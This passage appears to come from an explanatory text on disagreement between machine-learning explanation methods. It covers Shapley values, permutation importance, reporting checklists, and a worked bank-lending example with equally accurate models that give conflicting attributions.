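Many practitioners choose an explanation method without any such procedure. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six popular methods on four real datasets and eight predictive models and found that the methods often disagreed. They also interviewed data scientists and ran an online study of how data scientists handle these disagreements. Of those interviewed, 84% said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and there seemed to be no principled way to resolve them.

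The disagreements can be large. Sarpong and Commey report from the same research that the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means they rank the inputs in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. According to Ewald and colleagues, most participants relied on superficial criteria when choosing, such as a method's publication year or whether its output matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is especially unhelpful, because an explanation selected for agreeing with the data scientist is unlikely to reveal that she has misunderstood the model.

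Some disagreements between explanation methods disappear once we specify the question. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a data scientist who fits a random forest to 731 days of bicycle rentals. Permutation importance and leave-one-out importance both place temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since records began among the top six inputs, but in different orders. This may be partly because a model retrained without temperature can still learn a good deal from the season, whereas the existing model can't adapt when its temperatures are shuffled. She should use permutation importance to find out what her model relies on, and leave-one-out importance to find out which measurement she could stop collecting.

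Other disagreements are mistakes. Two programs that estimate interventional Shapley values for the same model, applicant and comparison group should give the same answer, apart from sampling error. If their answers don't converge with more samples, at least one program has a fault, and working out a two-input case by hand may reveal which.

Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers. This is true of a bare list of attributions, but much less so of specific claims. If one method leads a loan officer to tell an applicant that a raise will increase her score, and another leads him to tell her the opposite, querying the model will show which statement is wrong.

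Another response is to make the methods agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something a developer can control during training, so that different methods give more similar explanations of the finished model. This may spare a bank from defending two conflicting lists. But agreement between methods isn't evidence that they answer the reader's question. For model A, interventional, observational and causal Shapley values were identical, but none showed that a raise would lower the applicant's score.

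Sarpong and Commey's own proposal is a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. It rests on the argument that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that most of the assumptions come down to five choices:

- what it means for an input to be absent
- what the case is compared with
- what path the method follows from the comparison point to the case, for methods such as integrated gradients
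- which altered cases count as nearby, for methods such as LIME
- what quantity the method preserves as it passes credit back through a network's layers, for methods that work in this way

Only the first two matter for the Shapley values in the loan example. A bank could meet them with a short note in the file: "Other inputs drawn from their usual joint distribution, compared with applicants who narrowly passed in the first half of 2026." The note would let an examiner reproduce the 24-point shortfall without confusing it with the 25-point lead over the average applicant.

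The five choices describe how someone calculated a number, but a reader also needs to know what she can do with it. The bank should therefore add its claim, the model version, and the result of whatever check it ran. Even then, better documentation may not improve decisions, since none of the explanations that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested improved them.

### When equally accurate models disagree

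A bank can also get conflicting explanations from a single method if it applies the method to different models that predict equally well. Suppose income and monthly card spending both have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the best prediction of repayment is 0.5 × income + 0.5 × spending. One model uses only income and scores people at 0.95 × income, while another uses only spending and scores them at 0.95 × spending. Both models have a mean squared error 0.0475 above the noise.

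An applicant with a 1 on both inputs gets the same score from either model, but the interventional attributions differ:

| | Income | Spending | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| income model | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| spending model | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In a letter about her score, the bank should explain the model that produced the score. Averaging the two explanations would give each input 0.475, which describes neither model. A refusal letter under Regulation B that relied on such an average could also list a factor that the lender never scored.

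A claim about borrowers in general needs more caution. One model predicts repayment from income and the other doesn't, and they are equally accurate, so the bank has no reason to prefer either model's explanation. It can say that income and spending together carry information about repayment, since that holds for both models. It should also try a model with both inputs, which here would remove the extra 0.0475 of error and end the tie. If it finds no better model, it can retrain many times from different random starting points and count how often each input ranks first. If income leads in only about half of the runs, the bank shouldn't publish a ranking.

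If both inputs follow bell curves and the bank approves everyone with an above-average score, the two models also lead to different decisions for about 14% of applicants. For example, someone with an income of 1 and spending of −0.5 would get a loan under one model but not the other. It makes sense to send these cases to a loan officer. They are also the most informative cases to follow up, because the bank can't tell which model is better from the outcomes of people whom both models score alike. To follow them up, the bank would have to approve some of these disputed applicants at random, regardless of which model had turned them down.

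If the bank must choose one model, it should set the criteria before anyone sees the explanations. Otherwise it could pick the model whose explanations make its refusals look most acceptable. Reasonable criteria include how easily applicants can manipulate the model's inputs, whether the law allows the bank to use those inputs, and how likely their relationship to repayment is to change.

The two models are equally accurate on old loans but may not be on new ones. If customers cut their card spending by 1 in a recession without becoming less able to repay, the spending model would score everyone 0.95 too low. Its squared error would rise by about 0.90, while the income model's would stay the same. The attributions can't predict a recession, but they show which model depends on spending, so the bank can test that model on loans from the last time its customers cut back.
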